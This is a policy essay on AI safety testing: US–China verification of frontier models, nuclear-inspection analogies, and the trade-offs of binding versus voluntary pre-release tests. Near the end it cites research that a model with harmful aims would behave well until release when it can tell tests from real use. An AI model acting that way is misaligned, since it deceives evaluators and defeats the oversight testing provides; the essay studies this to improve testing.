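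On 10 November Bessent said he expected the United States and China "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. Afterwards Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). In the Chinese account, Xi asked for more coordination against AI safety risks (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). Neither account mentions testing. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement on safety, but the other two accounts do not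 confirm it. The presidents were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks September's limited results may already be close to the most that the US-China relationship allows. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, recommends "AI safety in parallel", which he calls modest and pragmatic. The phrase seems to mean that each government deals with its own companies and neither inspects the other. Exchanging test methods would fit that approach and help both sides understand what passing a test means, though neither could check that the other had run it.

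### States without frontier developers

Most governments will never have a leading developer to regulate, and they want other things from a testing regime. The September call included a request for expertise and evaluation in every region, partly to keep the gap between countries from widening (Hindustan Times, 2026). Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, went further at the General Assembly and raised the idea of a UN framework convention on AI safeguards, modelled on the approach to climate change.

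Under the approach used for climate treaties, states first sign a general convention and negotiate binding duties later. This makes joining easy, but the process is slow. Governments adopted the climate convention in 1992 and set the first binding emission targets in 1997, in the Kyoto Protocol, which the United States never ratified. A small state worried about the next AI model with cyberattack capabilities would benefit more from a test report this year than from duties agreed years later. It would also need people who could understand the report and decide which hospitals or banks to warn, so training may be as useful as the test results.

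### What inspectors would have to establish

If the United States and China agreed to test every model above a threshold and hold back those that failed, each would want to check three claims about the other: that it had declared every model above the threshold, that the models in use were the ones that had passed, and that the failed ones had stayed out of use. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, discusses how to turn governance goals into checkable claims like these and distinguishes three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. The table gives illustrative examples, several of which do not yet exist as working tools.

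| | Oversight | Proof | Infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Every model was declared** | Inspectors read training records; employees report hidden runs | A developer proves mathematically that its declared runs account for its computing | Officials count chips and measure data centres' power use |
| **The tested model is the one in use** | Evaluators inside the company compare versions | The two files have the same digital fingerprint | Chips report which file they are running |
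| **A failed model was held back** | Inspectors examine logs of internal use | A developer proves that its servers ran only approved models | Monitors limit and record data leaving the data centre |

**Undeclared models.** Large data centres are hard to hide, but a training run inside one is easier to hide. Based on the European Commission's example figures for Nvidia's H100, a centre with 100,000 of these chips could perform 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold, in 2.3 days, using about 0.6% of its yearly capacity. An inspector whose estimate of the year's computing was off by 1% could miss a run just above that threshold. A run of 10^26 operations would take 23 days, or 6% of the year, so it would be much harder to hide. States that distrust each other therefore have a reason to prefer a higher threshold than they would choose for safety alone.

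Inspectors could count chips and read electricity meters today if a government let them in. Those records would not show whether the chips were training a new model or answering customers' questions. Tools that could show this without exposing the company's secrets are much less mature. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose a US–China agreement to limit training, based on tracking AI chips. Tracking gets harder when a company rents chips abroad. In November the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. Enforcing that rule requires the data centres to know who their customers are, and inspectors would ask them for the same information.

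Employees may be the best source on hidden training runs. The governments that signed the Paris Call are planning secure, confidential channels for whistleblowers to report systemic risks, according to ABC Color. Canada or France could open such a channel quickly. An engineer in Hangzhou who contacted foreign inspectors would risk prosecution, so these channels would reveal more about AI development in democracies than in China.

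A company could submit one model for testing and release another. To detect this, the tester can use a standard program to compute a hash, a short code that changes if even one of the model's weights changes. An inspector later computes the hash of the file on the company's servers and checks that it matches. Hashing is old and reliable, but it doesn't prove that customers are using the file the inspector saw. Proving that requires trusted hardware or someone inside the data centre.

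An outsider can run a rougher check by sending the same questions to the public version and the tested one. If a substitute model would match the tested model's answers 95% of the time, the chance that it matches on all of 100 independent questions is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, so the check would almost certainly reveal the swap. The questions have to look like ordinary traffic, or the company could send them to the approved model and its customers' questions to another. Both checks can also flag harmless differences, because different chips can produce slightly different answers from identical weights, and even an update too small to need a new test changes the hash.

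A developer could keep using a model that failed testing for its own research, or pass it to its country's armed forces. It is easy to see whether a company sells a model, but much harder to see whether its engineers use it. Embedded evaluators with access to internal logs could notice use within the company, as METR's team at Anthropic perhaps could now. No military is likely to admit evaluators to check for military use. A treaty limited to civilian models would formally remove the need for that check, but each side would remain unsure which models the other's military was using.

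Shih and colleagues conclude that some of the mechanisms are more mature than others, and that practical arrangements need more research, testing and contact with authorities and industry. That fits Brundage and colleagues' estimate of late 2027 at the earliest for treaty-grade audits. In July 2026, leading figures from the major developers asked the US government to support work on tools for pacing AI development (Amodo, *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, 2026). Signatories of the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026) also describe progress on verification as urgent.

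### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check a government's declaration of its nuclear material against what they can count, weigh and measure. AI inspectors could do the same with chips and computing records, but they would also face measurement errors. A large reprocessing plant can separate about eight tonnes of plutonium a year, so an error of 1% is 80 kilograms, ten times the amount that the agency treats as enough for a bomb. The agency also uses seals and cameras because accounting alone could miss a loss that large, and inspectors would need some equivalent for data centres.

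Inspections of declared sites also failed to reveal Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme, which inspectors discovered after the 1991 Gulf War. The agency then drew up an additional protocol, which gives inspectors wider access in the states that accept it. An AI agreement that covered only declared data centres would have the same weakness that the protocol was meant to fix.

The comparison with nuclear safeguards fails because AI models can be trained quickly and copied. The agency aims to detect the diversion of separated plutonium within about a month, but the data centre described above could finish a dozen training runs of 10^25 operations in that time. Stealing plutonium also reduces the stockpile, whereas a model can be copied without removing the original. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up a terabyte, which fits on a memory card.

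The comparison with nuclear inspections also fails politically. The Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges states without nuclear weapons to accept inspection. The United States and China are among the five recognised nuclear powers, which have no such duty and let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect only the civilian sites they choose to offer. The agency's board reports violations to the UN Security Council, where both countries have a veto. The nuclear system has therefore never had to inspect these two countries without their consent, which is what an AI regime would need most.

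US-Soviet arms control is a better precedent. In 1974 the two countries signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, then argued for years about whether either could measure the other's explosions. In 1988 each let the other's scientists bring instruments to its test site and measure a real explosion. The treaty came into force in 1990, after they had agreed on how to measure explosions. American and Chinese engineers could similarly build a small data centre together, take turns trying to hide a training run in it, and see which tools detected it. This would require neither a treaty nor access to either country's best models, and it would fit the mutually trusted research that Shih and colleagues discuss.

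### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models avoid some of these difficulties. Anyone can compute the hash of a downloaded file and compare it with that of the tested model, so a swap is easy to detect. If a developer publishes a model it promised to hold back, people will notice without an inspection. But once the model is public, a government could only order websites to delete the file, and copies would remain on other people's computers.

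A test before publication can still achieve a lot. The developer could keep the weights private and sell access instead, remove dangerous material from the training data and retrain the model, or delay publication while defenders use the model to find and fix flaws in common software. The test has to include fine-tuning, because attackers will retrain the model as soon as they have it.

Once a model's weights are published, any state with enough computers and skilled staff can test it without asking the developer or its government. Its testers can alter the weights, inspect the activations and repeat another institute's experiment exactly. Such testing is the only part of a multilateral regime that could cover Chinese models immediately, even without Beijing's agreement. The results come too late to stop a release, but hospitals and banks can use them to decide what to prepare for.

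Defenders may have little time to prepare. In July 2026 Britain's AISI estimated that two leading Chinese open-weight models trailed the frontier by four to seven months on cyber tasks. If an American company withheld a model in January because it could break into well-defended networks, and the lag stayed the same, a comparable model might be free to download between May and August. The estimate covers two models and one kind of ability, so it is weak evidence about biology. Withholding the American model might also lengthen the lag, to the extent that Chinese developers distill American models. Even so, a regime that bound only American developers would mostly delay the spread of such models, and its value would depend on what defenders did in the meantime.

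### What a club could offer

A group of willing states could attract others by offering access to its markets, shared test results and early access to models for defenders. Market access has the most influence over companies. A developer that wanted customers in the European Union, Canada and Japan would be reluctant to refuse a test that all of them required. But it could launch in the United States first and take the test before launching in the group's countries. A criminal could then use the American version against a Canadian hospital from the first day. Controlling what businesses in member states buy would therefore address only part of the risk those states face.

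Shared results are cheaper to provide. On Brundage and colleagues' figures, ten members could pay for basic assessments of fifteen models for less than $1 million each. If the club published everything, other states would get the benefit without paying. It could instead publish general findings and send members the details of an attack early, along with help fixing the weakness it exploits. That would partly satisfy the September call's request for access in all regions while still giving states a reason to join.

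Early access for defenders would probably appeal most to governments that watched the Mythos affair from outside, but American companies own the models, and the US government can stop them from sharing access. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, notes that the June order took two leading models offline worldwide for 18 days.

The two leading powers are harder to bring in. The United States might value one recognised test in place of a dozen national ones. The obvious offer to China is chips, but Bessent says the most advanced one it may buy, Nvidia's H200, has attracted few orders while Chinese companies develop their own. Trump has acknowledged that China will make its own chips if the United States refuses to sell them, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).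 The more chips China makes itself, the less an inspector could learn from American sales records. Sun Chenghao, of Tsinghua University, suggests discussing chip exports in separate meetings to improve the atmosphere. That may help the talks survive, though it also removes their largest source of leverage.

A testing group open to any state willing to accept its tests would be harder to dismiss than one limited to American allies. Fu Cong has criticised "exclusive small circles" in technology that force countries to pick sides, referring to Pax Silica, and a group of only American allies would invite the same complaint.

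The ban on nuclear tests shows what such a club might achieve without the leading powers. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it, and the United States and China have signed but not ratified. An AI agreement should avoid such a clause. The treaty's members built its monitoring network anyway, and it detected all six North Korean nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. AI institutes could build a comparable network for open-weight models, which every member can download. The network would mostly miss closed models. Foreign instruments can record the waves from an underground explosion, but outsiders can measure little about a training run beyond the size of the building and the power it draws.

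## What binding and voluntary testing each gain and lose

A club of willing states, like any single government, must decide whether companies may refuse its tests. In the United States, OpenAI and Anthropic were asking for binding rules on their own products by September 2026, while President Trump praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing", according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*. House Speaker Mike Johnson also favoured voluntary commitments, but Senator Elizabeth Warren called self-regulation "a recipe for disaster", according to Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026).

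### The case for voluntary testing

Voluntary testing can start quickly. In May, Ball and Frazier (2026) proposed in *Kicking the Tires* that developers let CAISI test models with new capabilities two or three weeks before general release. If CAISI found a serious cyber threat, CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, could use an existing emergency fund to help hospitals or election offices prepare. CISA's director would first have to decide that a significant incident was likely imminent, but Congress would not have to pass a new law. Ball and Frazier doubted that the president could compel such tests under existing law, but thought companies would agree to them anyway because none would want to be blamed for a wave of cyberattacks after bypassing federal testers.

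Officials and companies can also change a voluntary test as soon as they find a fault in it. According to a SmarterX summary, Ball has argued that a safety standard written today could be obsolete in two to three months. But the same flexibility lets officials change what they want from a company without warning. By late June, Ball was complaining that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to release a model (Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026)).

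Testers may learn more from a company that wants to help them. Its engineers can suggest the settings that bring out a model's best performance, or mention odd behaviour that nobody asked about. If an answer could lead a regulator to block the product, the company's lawyers will want to check it first. Ball and Frazier add that leaks would discourage cooperation, so officials should protect what they learn as carefully as they protect reports of software flaws. But even a company that reports small faults can withhold one that would delay its launch. In a letter to Senate leaders published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), groups ranging from Consumer Reports to the Institute for Family Studies argued that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

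A law written too early could also require the wrong tests. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic expected serious dangers but did not know what form they would take or how best to test for them. A testing law might have created useless paperwork and missed the main risks, so the company supported transparency laws instead. Amodei believes Mythos has since made the danger undeniable. He now wants mandatory outside tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and wants government to have the power to block a release.

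Whether tests are ready to be written into law depends on the danger. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argues that hacking is the best candidate for a required test, because a model either exploits a flaw or doesn't, and that tests for help with biological weapons are far more contested. This supports a binding hacking test now, but Amodei's list of dangers also includes loss of control, for which researchers have no comparably simple measure of success.

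A voluntary promise can have legal consequences. Londono suggests that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, could enforce companies' public pledges. That would help if a company claimed to have run a test it had skipped, but it would do little if the company openly withdrew its pledge or had worded it vaguely.

### The case for binding testing

A law can, in Just Security's words, "bind the developer who would rather not be bound". That developer might be reckless, or might change its mind about working with the government. The leading American developers mostly cooperate already, so a law might change little in an ordinary year. It would matter most when one of them was in financial trouble or about to lose its lead.

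Commercial pressure has already weakened several companies' promises to pause. *The Case for Mandatory Pre-Deployment Safety Audits* attributes this to a lack of coordination between companies rather than a lack of goodwill. Governments also give way to pressure. In May, Trump refused to sign a draft order that gave officials up to 90 days with a new model, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks objected. The version he signed in June allowed 30 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). A statute would be harder to weaken than an order because Congress would have to vote on the change, but an agency could still enforce it half-heartedly.

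Companies may want a law because it binds their competitors, and a developer that expects its rivals to test can test without falling behind. OpenAI's policy chief wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that AI-accelerated research "demands more than voluntary commitments" (Lehane, 2026).

### An illustration with two companies

Suppose companies A and B sell similar models. The numbers here are invented. If both test or neither does, each has sales worth 10. Testing costs 1, and a company that tests alone also loses 4 in sales to its rival, perhaps because it launches later. A company that skips the test has an expected loss of *h*, the average cost of the lawsuits, recalls and lost customers that a test might have prevented.

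| | **B tests** | **B skips the test** |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | A gets 9, B gets 9 | A gets 5, B gets 14 − *h* |
| **A skips the test** | A gets 14 − *h*, B gets 5 | Each gets 10 − *h* |

If B tests, A gets 9 by testing and 14 − *h* by skipping. If B skips, A gets 5 by testing and 10 − *h* by skipping. In both cases A does better by testing only if *h* is above 5, so voluntary testing holds only under that condition.

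Whenever *h* is above 1, both companies would rather both test than have neither test. So if *h* is between 1 and 5, each skips testing even though both would prefer that they both test. At *h* = 3, each earns 7 instead of the 9 they could each have earned.

A penalty with an expected cost of *F* solves this if *h* + *F* exceeds 5. At *h* = 3, *F* must be more than 2. If inspectors catch only a quarter of the companies that skip testing, the fine itself must exceed 8, more than half of a company's sales of 14. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover would be only 0.42 on those sales, too little even if inspectors caught every offender. An order to withdraw the model would be a much stronger deterrent.

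The law works less well if it doesn't cover B. At *h* = 3, A tests to avoid the penalty and earns 5, while B skips testing and earns 11. With no law, each would have earned 7. The law still reduces sales of untested models from 20 to 14, but it shifts business from A to B. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* reports that American developers made this objection to mandatory tests, pointing to Chinese rivals with no equivalent duty. A government could respond by barring untested models from its market. B would then test if it would lose more than 2 in sales by staying out.

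The example leaves out customers who will pay for safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) analyzes a market in which businesses that build on an AI model bear some of the cost when it fails, so they pay more for a safer one. In that market, competition among these businesses generally increases the developer's investment in safety. If enough customers paid more for safer models, the lone tester would lose less than 4 or might even gain sales. But the paper does not cover catastrophic risks, which are the main reason for testing frontier models.

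The one-off choice also ignores that developers face each other repeatedly. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that repeatedly choose how fast to advance while safety research improves at a steady rate. It describes a pattern of restraint in which the leader moves a certain distance ahead of safety research, then pauses until that research or its rival catches up. Firms could therefore hold back without a law. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which summarises a model with the same set-up, adds that hidden capabilities make such restraint harder to sustain. This is a reason to share test results even where testing is voluntary.

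Other assumptions could make cooperation harder. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a race that lasts nine rounds on average. In each round, a company earns 2.4 if it acts unsafely while its rival acts safely, and 1 if both act safely. The company that is ahead at the end wins a prize of 100, far more than the 21.6 it could earn at most from nine unsafe rounds. If frontier developers expect a prize like that, the penalty for skipping a test would have to be much larger than in the two-company example.

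Most importantly, *h* counts only the company's own losses and omits harm to other people. Suppose *h* is 0.5 because most victims of a cyberattack could never prove which model the attacker used. Both companies would then prefer a world without testing, however much the public would gain from it. They would have no reason to ask for a testing law, so the government would have to impose one.

### The cost of delay

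Testing takes time, and AI models improve quickly. Anthropic and the British institute have both estimated that the length of task a leading model can complete doubles about every four months. On that trend, that length grows by a factor of 2^(*d*/120) during a delay of *d* days. If the best models could do ten-hour tasks when testing began, they could do tasks of about 12 hours after 30 days and 17 hours after 90.

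These gains can be compared with how long a leading developer stays ahead. The median lead on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, lasted about seven weeks. The 60-day window below comes from the American AI Security Act, a bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November. It would require a 30-day NSA review that officials could extend by 30 days, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

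| Length of delay | Origin | Growth in task length | Share of a seven-week lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| **14 days** | What some industry officials wanted | 1.08 times | 29% |
| **30 days** | The executive order of June | 1.19 times | 61% |
| **60 days** | The longest review in the House bill | 1.41 times | 122% |
| **90 days** | The draft order of May | 1.68 times | 184% |

If only one developer waited 90 days to release a model, it could lose its lead and then fall behind for weeks. *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing* calls 90 days "more than an entire product cycle". If every developer waited equally long, the leader would usually keep its place. That favours a binding rule, because under a voluntary one a rival can gain by refusing to wait. A company can reduce the delay by letting outsiders test the model while its own staff prepare the launch.

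The same waiting period for every model would delay releases by one to three months. This wouldn't necessarily slow progress, provided developers could train the next model in the meantime. But users would get each improvement later, and hospitals and software companies without early access as partners might wait longer for help finding flaws in their own systems.

A delay also keeps a new model inside the company for longer. Helen Toner, of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argued in remarks reproduced by Encode that many of the most worrying risks come from internal use. Barriers to release would not reduce those risks, and outside experts would wait longer for access to the model. Her objection is stronger against a rule that only postpones the launch than against one that gives outsiders access before staff use the model widely.

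### Barriers, vetoes and false reassurance

Testing rules can protect large companies from smaller competitors. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of seeking strict rules to lock in its own dominance. The framework in Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would partly address that criticism by covering only models trained with more than 10^25 operations by companies that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

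Brundage and colleagues' upper estimate for a basic outside assessment is $600,000, which is 0.06% of the budget of a company that spends $1 billion on research. That fee is a small burden, but delays and the need for specialist staff could be harder on a company that had only just crossed the threshold. Exempting smaller firms is risky, because a small developer could build a dangerous model by distilling a larger one.

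A power to block models could also become a political weapon. Cato Institute (2026) warned that an AI regulator like the Food and Drug Administration would probably punish companies the government disliked. In *Check Before Launch*, Sexton (2026) favours compulsory vetting but accepts that the White House could misuse it. He points out that the government already suspended Fable 5 without a testing law, and asks whether it would have treated OpenAI's GPT-5.5 the same way. A voluntary system doesn't remove the danger of favouritism, though a law could make it worse by giving officials a routine reason to intervene.

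Anthropic's draft bill, shared with members of Congress, would make it difficult to block a model's release. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), only the Commerce Department could ask for a block, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington. The department would have to show that the model could soon, and foreseeably, cause over $1 billion in damage or kill or badly hurt more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape. These conditions would protect a company from an official with a grudge, but a court might struggle to decide before a launch whether damage would reach $1 billion, and the model could go on sale if the evidence fell just short.

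A judge's involvement might also help the law survive a constitutional challenge. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) lists the First Amendment among the litigation risks of licensing AI models. If courts treated a model as speech, a rule requiring government permission before release could count as prior restraint, which they rarely allow. Courts have not settled how far First Amendment protection extends to a model's weights.

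Passing an official test can make a model seem safer than it is. Sexton calls a finding of safety "an assessment, not a scientific fact". If 10% of new models are dangerous, and a test catches 80% of those without failing any safe ones, a pass lowers the chance that a model is dangerous to about 2%. If the test catches only 20% of dangerous models, because they often recognise it and behave well, a pass lowers the chance only to about 8%.

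*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) uses game theory to explain why a model with harmful aims does best to behave well until release if it can tell testing from real use. Both binding and voluntary tests have this weakness, but customers and judges may give more weight to a government certificate. A certificate should therefore list the dangers that the testers examined and how sure they were, and should expire when the model changes.

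Binding rules among states can be especially slow to correct. Governments adopted an amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material in July 2005, but it took effect only in May 2016, after enough members had ratified it. A treaty that fixed AI tests in its main text could be out of date before it entered into force. Even during the 90-day procedure for technical changes under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the length of tasks that AI models can complete could grow by a factor of about 1.7. One benefit of a treaty being hard to change is that a government would also find it hard to abandon quietly when its own company is ahead.

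### Mixed designs

Governments could start with voluntary tests and set a date on which they become compulsory. Testers would have time to hire staff and discard bad tests, and companies would have a reason to help improve the tests they would later have to take. In the bargain Ball and Frazier offer, by contrast, companies cooperate partly to avoid a compulsory regime. Putting the date into law would remove that motive, but it would also remove the advantage of stalling.

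Most existing plans set no date for making testing compulsory. Hassabis's standards body would move from voluntary to compulsory participation, and the White House Accord says only that its measures might one day become law. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes making a CAISI evaluation compulsory once the centre has enough expertise and capacity. Congress could delay that requirement indefinitely by keeping the centre's budget small. A fixed date would avoid this, though it could arrive before the tests were ready. Lawmakers could start by requiring cyber tests and add tests for other dangers as methods improved.

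OpenAI would also let a developer release its model if CAISI missed the deadline, and would give CAISI no power to block a model that did badly. The developer would publish the findings and explain how it had responded. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that such a requirement is only as binding as CAISI's capacity allows. Gottheimer's bill is stronger because developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release, but it too allows release if the government runs out of time. Without some deadline, an understaffed agency could hold up every model. A compromise would be to let the developer release the model to trusted defenders when the deadline passed, and to everyone else a short time later.

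Another approach is to make the duty binding and leave the technical details flexible. In September, senators discussed letting the commerce secretary ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The negotiators also wanted a power to block unsafe models and planned to override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A "reasonable steps" duty would not write today's benchmarks into law, but it would leave developers unsure what was enough until an official or a court decided.

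Published technical standards could reduce that uncertainty if someone independent wrote them. In *What Amodei’s call for an AI pause gets wrong*, Ramos objects to an industry-controlled body because companies that profit from a model should not alone decide how much risk society accepts. Regulators could ask companies for technical advice but make the final decision themselves, and explain publicly each time they change a test.

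The FRONTIER Act would use licensed private auditors called independent verification organisations. An auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary, who could suspend the model even during development. Sexton notes two weaknesses: the companies would pay their own auditors, and nobody would have to decide before each launch whether the model should go on sale.

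Safe harbours would give legal protection to companies that submit to tests. In the two-company example, protection worth *S* works like a penalty for skipping, since the company tests if *h* + *S* exceeds 5. But if a tested model helped a criminal shut down a hospital, and the law shielded its developer, the hospital would bear the loss. The developer would also have less reason to keep looking for faults after the test. OpenAI opposes "blanket safe harbors", although it would benefit from such protection.

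Under a narrower version, courts could presume that a tested company had taken reasonable care, unless a victim showed that the company had hidden information or ignored a finding. Aviation offers a precedent for protecting candour. American pilots who promptly report an unintentional mistake to a confidential NASA scheme can usually avoid a penalty, but the protection does not cover crimes or accidents. An AI law could similarly protect a company that revealed a fault during testing, while leaving it liable if the model had already caused serious harm.

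Companies may also want protection from the government. Anthropic submitted Fable 5's safeguards to official testers before launch but had to withdraw the model days later. A law could let officials suspend a tested model only on new evidence and require a prompt hearing before a judge. That would give developers a reason to submit models for testing without excusing them from responsibility for harm their models caused.
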